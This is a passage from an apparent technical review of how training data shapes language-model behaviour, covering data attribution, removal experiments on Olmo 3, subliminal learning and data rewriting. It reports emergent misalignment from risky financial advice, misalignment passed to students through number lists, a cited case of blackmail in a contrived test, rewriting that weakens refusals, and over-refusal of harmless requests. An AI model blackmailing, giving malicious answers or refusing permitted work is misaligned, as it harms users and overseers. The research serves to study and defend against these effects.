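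Usable directions appeared after 0.22% of pretraining, roughly the first 13 billion tokens. They may exist earlier, but the method can't find them until the model can write coherent text. The traits developed at different times. The effect of steering towards "evil" had levelled off by about 12 billion tokens, while steering towards humour barely worked even at the end. Directions from early checkpoints still steered the finished assistant.

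If the same holds for the features that Vetter and colleagues studied, a causal test might take little enough compute to be practical. Researchers could repeat the first few billion tokens of pretraining without stories about villains and see whether the direction still appears. But the earliest directions had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with the ones at the end of pretraining, so later data changed them considerably, and the documents that first made a direction usable may not be the ones that gave it its final form.

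### Mechanistic Data Attribution

Researchers have run this kind of causal test on a simpler mechanism. An induction head is an attention head that continues repeated patterns: if the text contains "A B" and later "A" again, the head makes "B" more likely. Chen and colleagues traced such heads to training data with Mechanistic Data Attribution, which restricts the influence formula to the weights of one unit, $\theta_u$:

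$$\mathcal{I}_u(z) = -\,\nabla_{\theta_u} f^\top\, H_{\theta_u}^{-1}\, \nabla_{\theta_u}\mathcal{L}(z).$$

Here $f$ measures how well the unit performs its function. For an induction head, $f$ is how much the head adds to the score of the correct next token in repeated sequences of random tokens. The Hessian also covers only the unit's weights, so the EK-FAC approximation takes much less computation.

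Chen and colleagues trained four Pythia models, with 14 to 160 million parameters, and scored every training sequence from the period in which induction heads form. For the smallest model, they scored about a million sequences and selected the top 100,000. They then repeated the training, either ignoring the gradients of the selected sequences or inserting extra copies of them. Ignoring the gradients delayed the formation of induction heads, while inserting extra copies made the heads form sooner than extra copies of random sequences did.

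But the heads eventually reached similar scores in both conditions. They kept developing even when the researchers ignored a random 95% of the sequences in the period. The high-influence sequences were also spread evenly through training, and sequences from other stages could replace them. The selected data therefore affected how quickly the heads formed much more than whether they formed. Chen and colleagues conclude that the heads develop through steady accumulation and don't depend on a few special documents.

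Many of the selected sequences would look like junk to a human reader, including XML files with long encoded colour settings, LaTeX source, and strings such as "AczgAczgAczg". Repetition alone doesn't explain their effect, because control texts with the same repeated pairs and triples of tokens helped less. Synthetic data built from patterns in the smallest model's top sequences raised the largest model's induction score by 9.84%, compared with 2.56% for data built from the largest model's own top sequences.

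Restricting the formula to one unit's weights excludes indirect causes. An induction head relies on an earlier head that records which token came before each position. Suppose the induction head's score is $f = ab$, where $a = 0.1$ is a weight in the earlier head and $b = 1$ is one of the induction head's own weights. A document that raises $a$ by 0.1 raises the score by 0.1, ten times as much as a document that raises $b$ by 0.1. But the restricted formula assigns the first document zero influence. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that upstream effects are missing, but argue that adding up influence along the whole path would be noisy because it couldn't separate a document's effect on the earlier head from its effect on the induction head.

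The method is also hard to apply to persona features, because an SAE feature has no weights of its own in the language model. Chen and colleagues propose using the feature's weights in the autoencoder, but the autoencoder is trained separately, so training the language model never adjusts those weights. So far, they have only shown examples of the texts this version selects, such as LaTeX formulas for a feature that responds to mathematical notation. Concept Influence, which uses the weights before the chosen layer, seems better suited to a persona direction.

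### Data that changes the outcome

Chen and colleagues deleted at most a tenth of the sequences, and only during one period of training, so the model still saw many repeated patterns. A more thorough intervention can prevent the heads from forming. In *Patterning*, Wang and Murfet (2026) trained a 3-million-parameter model and changed how much individual tokens counted towards the loss.

They chose the tokens using susceptibilities, a covariance measure related to the Bayesian influence function. Susceptibilities estimate how giving a token more weight would change how much each attention head's parameters can vary without raising the loss. The tokens most closely tied to induction were often parts of rare biological terms appearing for the second time in a text. Setting the weight of such tokens to zero almost entirely prevented induction heads from forming. Doubling or quadrupling the weight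 made the heads form sooner, and models with quadrupled weights often had three induction heads instead of the usual one or two.

The two experiments are compatible. Induction heads depend on a pattern that many documents share, not on any particular document. If persona features form in a similar way, removing the 1,000 documents that most activate one would probably just delay it, because ordinary web text includes many other documents with villains. To prevent the feature from forming, developers might have to remove nearly all such text.

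Data can also determine which of two mechanisms a model learns. In another experiment, Wang and Murfet trained small transformers to recognise correctly formed strings of brackets. Two rules fit all the training data: checking that the brackets nest properly, or only checking that there are equal numbers of opening and closing brackets. The rules give different answers for strings such as "))((", which were not in the training data. On the original data, most models learned to count, but some learned to check nesting.

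Wang and Murfet then added strings that nest properly except for two extra closing brackets at the end. Both rules reject these strings, so they don't directly favour either rule. Yet all 100 models trained on the new data learned to count. A search for examples that resemble proper nesting would find these strings, but training on them eliminated the nesting rule. Wang and Murfet had predicted this from the strings' effect on each solution's complexity. A second set of added strings shifted models towards nesting, also as predicted, though measurements showed it worked for a different reason than they had expected.

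### Two routes to a change in refusals

Induction heads have a known function, but researchers rarely know in advance which units carry a behaviour such as refusal. Habibi, Lee and Seif El-Nasr (2026), in *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution*, therefore attribute training data to a formula that predicts the behaviour from SAE features. They use 75 features from layer 10 of Llama 3.2 3B. The matrix $X$ contains the features' coefficients on a set of test prompts, and $Y$ contains the log-probability that the model begins each answer with "I can't". Ridge regression, a linear fit with a penalty on large weights, gives each feature a weight:

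$$W = U^{-1}X^\top Y, \qquad U = X^\top X + \lambda I.$$

To score a training pair, they take a single gradient step on it and measure the changes in $X$ and $Y$. To first order, the weights change by

$$\Delta W \approx U^{-1}\Big[X^\top\big(\Delta Y - \Delta X\,W\big) + \Delta X^\top\big(Y - XW\big)\Big].$$

The $\Delta X$ terms describe changes in how the model represents the prompts, and the $\Delta Y$ term describes changes in how likely it is to refuse.

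With one prompt, one feature and no penalty, the weight is just the refusal score divided by the activation. Suppose the activation is 2 and the refusal score is 4, in arbitrary units. Training could then change the model in several ways:

| What training does | Activation | Refusal score | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Raises the activation, and refusal rises in proportion | 2.5 | 5 | 2 |
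| Makes the same activation lead to more refusal | 2 | 5 | 2.5 |
| Raises the activation without affecting refusal | 2.5 | 4 | 1.6 |

A probe fixed before training measures only the activation. It correctly detects the change in the second row. In the third row, its reading stays at 2, although the model now refuses more. In the fourth row, it detects an increase that has no effect on refusals.

More generally, if a behaviour is roughly $cx$, where $x$ is the feature's activation and $c$ is how strongly later layers respond to it, a small amount of training changes the behaviour by

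$$\Delta(cx) \approx c\,\Delta x + x\,\Delta c.$$

The fixed probe can detect $\Delta x$ but not $\Delta c$. Ranking training examples by a direction in the original model has the same limitation, and so does Concept Influence.

The two parts of Habibi and colleagues' formula do not match these two routes exactly. $\Delta Y$ is the total change in refusal, including any part caused by changed activations. In the second row of the table, the $\Delta Y$ term adds 0.5 to the weight and the $\Delta X$ terms subtract 0.5, even though the later layers respond exactly as before. The net change in the weight is therefore a better indication than a large $\Delta Y$ that the later layers' response has changed.

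### A feature for religious and ethnic groups

One of the 75 features responds mainly to requests to characterise religious or ethnic groups. Before any fine-tuning, its weight was negative, so higher activation predicted less refusal. The negative weight reflects a gap in the model's safety training. The model refused only 32.0% of the 50 prompts that activated the feature most, compared with 42.9% overall.

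Habibi and colleagues then scored 200 training pairs, half of them harmful requests with refusals and half harmless requests with helpful answers. All the pairs moved the feature's weight towards refusal, but the refusals moved it further. Both kinds of pair changed the feature's activation by about the same amount, and the difference came from the probability of refusing. A probe for this feature would therefore have missed most of the difference between the two kinds of pair.

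The pair with the largest effect on the weight was a refusal to "Identify the reasons why someone cannot speak English". A refusal to write a story about murdering a warthog strengthened the link between refusal and violent scenes. Less expectedly, it also strengthened the link between refusal and religious or ethnic groups, and slightly strengthened the link between compliance and requests about copyright.

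These results describe the fitted formula, which is only a rough model of Llama's refusals. It classified 64–70% of unseen prompts correctly, and on the set that mixed harmful and harmless prompts, it was just 1.6 percentage points more accurate than always guessing "comply". In five of six experiments, the researchers consider the feature with the largest positive weight an artefact of the fitting, because higher activation went with less refusal. The target also misses the roughly 12% of refusals that don't begin with "I can't". The scores assume a single small training step. The researchers also fixed the 75 features before fine-tuning, so the formula can't include a feature that emerges during training.

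Retraining gave the method tentative support. After fine-tuning on all 200 pairs, the model responded appropriately to 79.5% of 200 test prompts, by refusing harmful requests or answering harmless ones. When a reviewer used the scores to find and remove pairs with unintended effects before training, the model responded appropriately to 84.0%, or nine more prompts. With automatic removal, the figure was only 80.0%. Each condition had one training run, and none removed random pairs for comparison, so the gain might not come from the scores. Before any fine-tuning, the model responded appropriately to 85.0%, although it refused fewer of the harmful requests.

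### When a fixed probe fails

A fixed probe can also fail because the model's representation of the information has shifted. In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (2026), probes trained before fine-tuning lost accuracy afterwards, but retraining them on the new activations restored most of it. The model still represented the distinction, but along a somewhat different direction. However, *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) reports that harmfulness probes can transfer to successors trained on a stronger model's reasoning, even though the representation rotates.

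Retraining a probe doesn't help when later layers have come to respond differently to the representation it reads. Suppose fine-tuning teaches a model to comply with requests that it still represents as harmful. A probe for harmfulness could remain accurate, with or without retraining, while the model stops refusing those requests. *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2026) describes a similar effect in models fine-tuned on data that leaves out some rules of an artificial grammar. Their behaviour changes quickly, while their representations drift slowly.

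Whether a probe can detect a change also depends on its layer. If fine-tuning alters only the weights after layer 10, activations at layer 10 stay the same on any given text, but activations at some later layer must change for the answers to change. A probe at that later layer may detect the change if the change lies partly along the probe's direction. A more direct test is to copy the original model's layer-10 activations, at every position, into the fine-tuned model while both process the same text. If the fine-tuned model still predicts different next tokens from the original, the difference comes from weights after layer 10, and no probe at that layer or earlier could have revealed it.

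## When removing the data leaves the behaviour in place

Deleting the training sequences that contributed most to forming induction heads only delayed their formation. Rosser and Lee found a similar result for whole behaviours. When they removed the fine-tuning examples that seemed most responsible for a behaviour of Olmo 3 and retrained the model, the behaviour usually came back. By contrast, deleting the preference pairs that Goodfire's probe ranked highest removed most of OLMo 2's harmful answers, and this difference needs explaining.

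### A reduced fine-tuning run

Rosser and Lee started from the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model as it stood after mid-training. Repeating the full supervised fine-tuning dozens of times would have cost too much, so they trained a rank-64 adapter on a 1% sample of the data, about 25,000 examples. They then looked for behaviours that differed between the mid-trained model and the fine-tuned one, and settled on seven:

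- using bold text and other structured formatting
- presenting both sides of a question
- referring to ethical frameworks such as utilitarianism
- leaning towards politically liberal answers
- leaning towards the Chinese government's positions
- telling users that their feelings are valid
- refusing harmful requests and redirecting the user

For each behaviour, a language model graded the answers to 100 questions. The researchers ranked the training examples with four kinds of method. The first was EK-FAC, and the second was a probe trained on answers that a larger Olmo model had written to show the behaviour strongly or not at all. The third, activation matching, compares how fine-tuning shifted the activations on a training example with how it shifted them on questions that bring out the behaviour. The fourth was a language-model judge that read and scored every example. The researchers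 then removed the top 10% or 25% of each ranking, retrained the adapter, and compared the result with that of removing the same number of random examples.

For most behaviours, no method clearly beat random removal. Refusal was the main exception, and the probe and the judge worked best on it. Removing the examples the probe selected for ethical frameworks also seemed to work, but that training run had probably failed to produce an assistant, since the retrained model scored like the mid-trained one on every other behaviour too.

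The case of "your feelings are valid" is the most surprising. Only about 0.2% of the examples, or 50 documents, contain "valid" together with a word like "feelings" or "concern". Removing 2,500 documents did not make the model say the phrase any less. This would be stronger evidence if we knew that the 2,500 included those 50. The judge's instructions were to ignore a document's topic and look for indirect signs such as deference and hedging, so some of the 50 may not have been removed. Removing the documents found by a keyword search would have been a more direct test.

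Rosser and Lee tested bold text directly by deleting every double asterisk, the markup for bold, from the training data. The share of answers with bold text did not fall.

Adapters trained only on coding problems, or only on reasoning and science problems, still showed most of the behaviours, including the liberal lean and the habit of presenting both sides. The tendencies to use bold text and validate feelings were weaker than after training on the full sample, and refusal did not increase.

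### A control with a known cause

The methods may simply have been too weak to find the right examples. To check this, Rosser and Lee mixed 6,000 examples of risky financial advice, which cause emergent misalignment, with 6,000 harmless conversations. They used each method to remove half of the mixture:

| Examples removed by | Risky-finance examples left | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|---|
| No removal | 6,000 | 18.7% |
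| Random choice | 2,981 | 13.9% |
| EK-FAC | 1,751 | 12.2% |
| Activation matching | 1,942 | 6.1% |
| Probe | 1,417 | 2.7% |
| Language-model judge | 163 | 0% |
| Known source | 0 | 0% |

All four methods found more bad advice than chance would, and three of them greatly reduced the misalignment. EK-FAC left fewer bad examples than activation matching but twice the misalignment. Either it left the more harmful ones, or the two training runs differed by chance.

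The control was much easier than the main experiment because half the mixture was bad advice and the researchers removed exactly that many examples. Had they removed only 10% of the mixture, even a perfect ranking would have left 4,800 bad examples out of 10,800, and the random removal shows that a similar proportion still produces plenty of misalignment. So the control shows that the methods can identify openly bad advice, but not that a 10% removal would reveal a cause that makes up much of the dataset.

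### Three explanations

Rosser and Lee consider two explanations. The mid-trained model may already contain an assistant persona with most of these behaviours, which any assistant-like training brings out. Or fine-tuning may teach the behaviours through small contributions from all the data. A third possibility is that a few examples are responsible and the methods missed them. The three predict different results:

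| Explanation | Removing the top-ranked 10% | Training on code alone | Mid-trained model, once it answers like an assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| An existing persona | No better than random removal | The behaviour appears | Already shows the behaviour |
| Small contributions from all the data | Barely better than random removal | The behaviour appears if code contributes too | Does not show it |
| A few examples that the methods missed | No better than random removal | The behaviour does not appear, unless those examples are code | Does not show it |

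The code-only result is evidence against the third explanation for the political lean and the both-sides habit, since the examples one would suspect of causing them are unlikely to be programming problems. It does not help distinguish between the first two explanations.

A small calculation shows why removal can't separate them either. Suppose each example adds an amount $w_i$ to the behaviour, and these amounts are normally distributed with mean $\bar w$ and standard deviation $s$. If a ranking correlates with the true amounts at $\rho$, deleting its top 10% removes a share of about

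$$0.1\left(1 + 1.755\,\rho\,\frac{s}{\bar w}\right)$$

of the behaviour. With $s$ at half of $\bar w$ and $\rho = 0.3$, that is 12.6%, compared with 10% for random deletion. A test of 100 questions would not reliably detect the difference. When the cause is diffuse in this way, an imperfect ranking and a useless one look the same.

A redundant cause also produces a null result, because a small number of examples is enough to produce the behaviour and the rest are spare, as with the bad career advice. With a diffuse cause, every example contributes a little, so the behaviour weakens steadily as data is removed. Rosser and Lee tested larger and larger removals only for the both-sides habit, using the judge's ranking. The behaviour declined as they removed more data, and just as fast when they removed random examples. This fits a diffuse cause, but it also fits a model that gradually stops acting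 like an assistant as its training set shrinks.

*Where Do LLM Values Come From?* offers some further support for diffuse causes in Olmo 3's training data. It predicted how training would change the model's values about as well from a random 1% of a dataset as from all of it, which it takes as a sign that the values were spread through the data. This rules out a handful of documents as the cause, but a single uncommon kind of document could still be responsible, because a random 1% contains each kind in its usual proportion.

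### Taught and elicited behaviour

A training stage *teaches* a behaviour if the model learns it there, and *elicits* it if the model could already produce it and the training only makes it appear more often. Both terms are relative to a particular stage, so fine-tuning can elicit a habit that mid-training taught.

Three tests help tell them apart. One is to write the start of the untrained model's answer (a "prefill") and see whether the model continues with the behaviour. Mid-trained models often stray from the question, so a low score may only mean that the model wasn't answering. Rosser and Lee began the mid-trained model's reasoning with "Okay, ", and separately looked only at answers that a judge considered usable from an assistant. Both steps moved the model's scores towards those of the fine-tuned model, and for some behaviours this closed the gap. Gaps remained for bold text, validating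 feelings and refusal. But only 4% to 30% of the mid-trained model's answers were usable, depending on the behaviour, so some of these comparisons are based on only a few answers.

In a stricter version, they cut off the published fine-tuned model's answers just before the behaviour appeared, then had both that model and the mid-trained one continue them. The two models did much the same for most behaviours. The mid-trained model fell short on validating feelings and refusal, which suggests that fine-tuning taught those two. But a long prefix can hint at what comes next, so this test may exaggerate what the mid-trained model would do without one.

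Another test is to train the model on a narrow, unrelated domain, such as code. If the behaviour still appears, the model didn't need examples of it at this stage. The last test is to add the suspected examples to that narrow dataset. When Rosser and Lee added the top quarter of the probe's or the judge's ranking for refusal to the coding data, refusals returned and were more frequent than in the model trained without the top 10%. Adding an equal number of random examples instead would show how much of this depends on the selection.

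The researchers also repeated parts of the study from the pretrained model, before mid-training. This model needed four times as much training to become a coherent assistant, and then showed mostly the same behaviours. Training it on a narrow domain reproduced them less fully than training the mid-trained model did, and filtering worked somewhat better, especially for validating feelings. Mid-training therefore seems to have supplied part of the persona. Its data included Tulu 3, an instruction dataset that the developers later reused for fine-tuning, so removing a conversation from the fine-tuning data may leave intact what the model learned in mid-training.

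Rosser and Lee's results don't support a simple rule that developers can filter out taught behaviours but not elicited ones. Validating feelings looked taught, yet filtering the mid-trained model's fine-tuning data failed to remove it. Emergent misalignment looks largely elicited, because the toxic-persona direction existed before the fine-tuning, yet removing the bad financial advice eliminated the misalignment. The success of filtering depends on whether the remaining data would also produce the behaviour. Almost any of Olmo 3's fine-tuning data brings out an assistant, whereas harmless conversations don't bring out a malicious persona.

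The study covers one model family, and its adapters produced a weaker assistant than full training does. That assistant's answers were usable 49% of the time, compared with 98% for the published model, and the models that scored lower on a behaviour often scored lower as assistants too. The full dataset is also a hundred times larger, so fifty documents about valid feelings would become roughly five thousand. Full fine-tuning might teach things that this short run could only elicit.

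### Subliminal learning

A diffuse cause can look nothing like its effect. Subliminal learning is the transfer of a trait from one model to another through data with no visible relation to the trait. In the original experiment, published in *Nature* in 2026, Cloud and colleagues instructed a "teacher" model to love owls, for example, and then had it continue lists of random numbers. They discarded any answer that contained more than numbers and trained a "student" model on the rest, without the instruction.

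Nature Asia's *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026) reports that a GPT-4.1 student, when asked, named its teacher's favourite animal or tree more than 60% of the time, compared with 12% when the teacher had no favourite. Computer code also transmitted the preferences. Numbers from a misaligned teacher made the student give harmful answers, even though the researchers had filtered out numbers with negative associations.

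The effect occurred mainly when teacher and student were the same model, and a short derivation suggests why. Let the student's weights be $\theta_0$ and the teacher's $\theta_0 + \Delta$, where $\Delta$ is small and includes the trait. If the student trains to match the teacher's predictions on any text, its first step changes its weights by approximately

$$\eta F\Delta, \qquad F = \mathbb{E}\big[J^\top \Lambda J\big],$$

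where $J$ contains the derivatives of the student's token scores with respect to its weights and $\Lambda$ is the covariance matrix of its predicted tokens. $F$ has no negative eigenvalues, so $\Delta^\top F \Delta \geq 0$. The student can't move away from the teacher, whatever the text is about. A student with different initial weights has no such guarantee, because its predictions differ from the teacher's for countless reasons besides the trait.

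The shared starting point helps but is not strictly necessary. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) trained many small Pythia models on numbers from teachers that preferred a certain animal. When students had the same base model as the teacher, 97% ended with a stronger preference than any control student. This fell to 19% when the students' base model had different initial weights and a different order of pretraining data. Among these students, the median gain in the animal's probability was 35.3 percentage points with the same base model and 0.8 with a different one. When students learned from the teacher's full probabilities instead of sampled numbers, sharing a base model gave no consistent advantage.

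Transfer between larger models from different families is weak too. In *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) trained a Qwen student on numbers from a misaligned Qwen teacher, and 45.2% of the student's answers were malicious. When the numbers came from misaligned Llama and Gemma teachers, the rate was at most 0.42%.

Researchers also disagree about how much the effect depends on the training method. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found that it peaked at intermediate adapter ranks and disappeared with full fine-tuning. Tang and colleagues did get it with full fine-tuning, though in a model with only 160 million parameters. The effect can also depend on the system prompt. One of Nief and colleagues' student models mentioned wolves in 50.4% of answers under the system prompt used in training, but in 12.9%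 without it, close to the original model's 8.9%. A developer who tested that model only without the prompt would have missed most of the transfer.

Rosser and Lee raise the possibility that subliminal learning could explain why code alone gave Olmo 3 its assistant habits. Subliminal learning transfers only weakly between model families, so this explanation is less likely if models from other families wrote the code examples. But a related cause seems to operate in Google's Gemini. *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail* traces two of Gemini's traits, confusion about dates and blackmail in a contrived test, largely to the model that wrote its fine-tuning data.

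### What could detect a subliminal cause

In the original study, neither language-model judges nor models given many examples in their prompts could identify the trait by reading the data (recounted in Hadley and Gultepe, 2026, *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*). The judge that reduced misalignment to zero in the finance control would have nothing to recognise in lists of numbers.

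A probe on the original model does no better. Hadley and Gultepe used a steering vector to bias some teachers towards an animal, then ran the original model on numbers from these teachers and on ordinary numbers. The difference in average activations was unrelated to the steering vector. The average gradient with respect to the activations was related to it, clearly in a small Gemma model and less clearly in Llama 3.1 8B. This makes sense because the gradient depends on how the numbers differ from the model's own predictions, and the teacher's trait shows only in that difference. But when a system prompt had biased the teacher, the gradients revealed nothing.

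Even a gradient that contains the trait can point in a misleading direction, because training pushes the student along $F\Delta$ and not along $\Delta$. For example, if $\Delta = (1, 3)$ and $F$ multiplies the first entry by 10 and the second by 0.1, the push is $(10, 0.3)$, and the trait's larger entry has become the smaller one. Multiplying by $F^{-1}$ recovers $(1, 3)$ but also magnifies sampling noise in the second entry. Chen, Ding and colleagues' *Why Subliminal Learning Needs So Much Data* (2026) partly undid $F$, which brought the gradient closer to the teacher's steering vector for all five traits, but it used the known vector to choose the strength of the correction. A few hundred examples were enough to recover the vector almost exactly from the teacher's full probabilities, which have no sampling noise, while tens of thousands were not enough with sampled numbers.

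EK-FAC includes a curvature correction of this kind, and it was the most consistent gradient method in Weckbecker, Jena and colleagues' *Can Data Attribution Filter Out Subliminal Learning?* (2026). For a preference for dogs in a small Qwen model, the top 10% of tokens by EK-FAC score had the same effect as the whole dataset. Ranking entire lists of numbers was much less reliable, and for Olmo 3 no method clearly separated the influential lists from the others, except when the preference was for dogs. Part of the signal lies in scattered tokens where teacher models with different favourites would choose different numbers, so averaging over a list dilutes it. Masking those tokens usually worked better than EK-FAC, but finding them requires several teachers with other preferences, which a developer investigating an unknown trait won't have.

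A direction can still be useful if one measures its effect on the loss. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) computed the average shift that a trait's system prompt causes in a model's activations. Steering the original model along this shift made the number lists from its biased copy more likely. This test is close to the score $-v^\top g_m$, which is the fall in loss per unit of steering. The student also seems to learn this shift, because almost no preference transferred when the shift was removed from the teacher's activations while the teacher wrote the numbers. However, Hadley and Gultepe could not reproduce the transfer from prompted teachers by training a steering vector on those teachers' numbers, so a single direction may not be the whole mechanism in every model.

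Liu and colleagues make a similar comparison without using a direction. They measure how much more likely a list becomes when the model has the biased system prompt instead of a neutral one. This gap was larger on average for lists from biased teachers, but it hardly predicted the effect of one training step on a single list, with a correlation between 0.05 and 0.27. When they sorted the lists into ten groups and trained a student on each, the correlation between a group's average gap and the student's drift towards the trait was between 0.77 and 0.85. The correlation is higher for groups because averaging over many lists cancels most of the noise in individual ones. Researchers can therefore use the gap to identify a suspicious dataset, but not to identify which examples to delete.

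Some behaviours may not come from any particular training examples. Tang and colleagues counted how often each number came first in a biased teacher's answers, then filled new lists with numbers drawn independently at those frequencies. The new lists retained 40–92% of the transfer in Pythia models, but only 5–36% in Olmo models. Where frequencies carry the trait, the cause is a slight surplus of some numbers across the whole dataset rather than any individual list.

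Both likelihood comparisons also require a guess about the trait. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) avoids this by optimising a prompt until it reflects what a model would learn from the data. The study applied this method to ordinary preference pairs, selected because a biasing prompt made a teacher model favour the accepted answer more strongly. The recovered prompts reflected the hidden trait, even when the model doing the search was not the one that had selected the pairs.

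## Deleting, reweighting and rewriting data, and steering during training

After finding an example that influences a behaviour, a developer still has to work out how to change the behaviour by acting on that example. Rosser and Lee only deleted examples, but a developer can also keep the prompt and replace the answer, or keep the whole example and change what the model learns from it.

Luo and colleagues compared several options on the same examples. They fine-tuned four open models with 1 to 7 billion parameters on 64,000 instruction examples, which they ranked with EK-FAC by influence on abstention. They then took 1,600 examples (2.5% of the data) from the top or the bottom of the ranking and repeated the training with one of four changes:

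- Deletion removed the examples.
- Upweighting counted them twice in the loss.
- Aligned rewriting replaced each answer with one of 80 stock abstentions.
- Opposed rewriting replaced each answer with one of 20 stock statements of compliance, such as "Absolutely, I am fully ready to comply with your request."

Deletion and upweighting did not reliably beat the same change to random examples, and larger weights and larger selections didn't help. Rewriting moved abstention in both directions, and generally moved it further when the researchers rewrote more examples. The table gives the share of unanswerable questions on which each model abstained after aligned rewriting:

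| Model | Original data | Random examples rewritten | Top of the ranking rewritten | Bottom of the ranking rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 1B | 35.4% | 38.5% | 43.0% | 49.0% |
| Qwen 3.5 2B | 47.5% | 47.6% | 56.1% | 63.2% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 42.0% | 47.5% | 62.8% | 49.3% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 46.9% | 50.2% | 59.7% | 63.3% |

The models abstained more often but became no better at distinguishing answerable questions from unanswerable ones, and overall accuracy hardly changed. Judging by the last column, OLMo 2 7B newly declined about one answerable question for every unanswerable one. However, abstention rose most on the two kinds of question that the ranking had targeted, those with no known answer and those with a false premise.

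### Why rewriting has more leverage

Let $\mathcal{I}(x, y)$ be the influence score of a training example with prompt $x$ and answer $y$, and let $\tilde y$ be the new answer. To first order, the three kinds of change have these effects on the target:

$$\Delta f_{\text{delete}} \approx -\frac{\mathcal{I}(x,y)}{N}, \qquad \Delta f_{\text{double}} \approx \frac{\mathcal{I}(x,y)}{N}, \qquad \Delta f_{\text{rewrite}} \approx \frac{\mathcal{I}(x,\tilde y) - \mathcal{I}(x,y)}{N}.$$

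Suppose the original answer scores 0.1 and an abstention in its place would score 2. Deletion changes the target by $-0.1/N$ and rewriting by $1.9/N$. The original score limits only the effect of deletion. When Luo and colleagues recalculated the scores with abstentions in place of the original answers, the scores rose in every group, and those at the bottom of the ranking went from negative to positive.

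The earlier derivation of Concept Influence suggests why the original score helps to choose examples for rewriting. Rewriting replaces the push from the training answer but keeps the prompt, and the kernel $M$, which determines how well a push carries over to other texts, also depends on the prompt. An example with a strongly positive or negative score probably has a prompt that helps training carry over well. Consistent with this, ranking by the absolute size of the score also worked well for aligned rewriting.

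### Selecting examples with an "unanswerable" direction

Luo and colleagues also trained a linear probe to distinguish answerable from unanswerable questions, then selected the training examples that lay furthest along its direction. With opposed rewriting, this selection weakened abstention about as much as the influence ranking did, but with aligned rewriting it strengthened abstention far less than the ranking did.

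Their explanation is that many of the examples furthest along the direction already had abstentions as answers. Replacing one abstention with another teaches the model almost nothing new, while replacing it with a statement of compliance trains the model to do the opposite. The vector filter has the same weakness, because the examples with the most extreme influence scores were further along the direction than average but weren't the furthest.

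The explanation is plausible, but the experiment doesn't isolate it. A direct test would select only examples that lie far along the direction and don't already have an abstention as the answer. If these worked as well as the influence-selected examples, a developer could replace the gradient calculation with a probe and a check of the answers. In a wider comparison on the smallest model, the probe had the stronger effect early in opposed training, but signed influence scores produced the largest lasting decrease.

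### Refusal

The same procedure gave a similar pattern for refusals of harmful requests in OLMo 2 7B. On HarmBench, a benchmark of harmful requests, the original model had a safety score of 0.841. Opposed rewriting of the top-ranked examples lowered it to 0.416, compared with 0.631 for random examples. Deletion and upweighting left it between 0.806 and 0.863. Aligned rewriting raised it only to 0.859, but raised the score on another benchmark, WildJailbreak, from 0.792 to 0.880. On WildJailbreak, opposed rewriting of random examples lowered the score about as much as opposed rewriting of the top-ranked ones, so the ranking was not always useful.

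Aligned rewriting also lowered the score on XSTest, which includes harmless requests that sound dangerous, from 0.516 to 0.252. Luo and colleagues interpret this drop as over-refusal. But opposed rewriting of the same examples also gave a score of 0.252, and a model that had learned to comply should not refuse more harmless requests. The two equal scores may reflect different mistakes, so the size of the over-refusal is uncertain.

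### Training as a tilt of the original model

Rewriting changes what an example demonstrates. Other methods leave the answer unchanged and are meant to stop the model from learning one aspect of it. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues, 2026) describes four of these methods as versions of one operation, which it calls explaining away a concept.

They start from the usual objective of preference training and reinforcement learning. The model should earn a high reward $r(x, y)$ without moving far from the original model $p_{\text{ref}}$:

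$$\max_p\ \ \mathbb{E}_{y \sim p}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \text{KL}\big(p \,\Vert\, p_{\text{ref}}\big),$$

where KL measures how different two distributions are, and $\beta$ sets the penalty for moving. Define

$$p^\star(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, p_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta},$$

where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Substituting this into the objective turns it into $-\beta\,\text{KL}(p \Vert p^\star) + \beta \log Z(x)$. The second term doesn't depend on $p$, and the first is largest when $p = p^\star$. The best policy is therefore the original model "tilted" towards answers with a high reward.

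Now suppose that the reward is a sum of contributions from separate concepts, such as correctness, politeness and bold text. If $c_i(x,y)$ scores how clearly an answer shows concept $i$, then

$$\log p^\star(y \mid x) = \log p_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x) + \frac{1}{\beta}\sum_i \log c_i(x,y) + \text{const}.$$

To stop the model from learning an unwanted concept $u$, one cancels the term $\log c_u$. Four methods aim to do this:

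| Method | Change during training | When the model is in use |
|---|---|---|
| Data filtering | Drop the examples or tokens that show the concept | No change |
| Inoculation prompting | Add an instruction that asks for the concept | Remove the instruction |
| Steering during training | Add the concept's direction to the activations | Remove the direction |
| Reward shaping | Subtract a score for the concept from the reward | No change |

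The sum assumes that the concepts are statistically independent. Suppose the true reward is $b + e$, where $b$ rewards bold text and $e$ rewards emoji, but the classifier for bold text measures $b + 0.5e$ because the two usually appear together. Subtracting its score leaves $0.5e$, so a developer who wanted less bold text has also halved the reward for emoji.

### Inoculation prompting

Two groups introduced inoculation prompting at about the same time. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on mathematics questions answered in Spanish and in capital letters. They put "You always speak in Spanish" in the system prompt during training and left it out afterwards. On ordinary requests, the model almost never answered in Spanish but still often used capitals.

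The framework explains why this could work. Let $q$ be the distribution of the training answers, and let $P$ be the added prompt. Training with the prompt has to turn $p_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x, P)$ into $q$. If the change it learns also applies when the prompt is absent, the result is

$$p(y \mid x) \propto p_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \frac{q(y \mid x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x, P)}.$$

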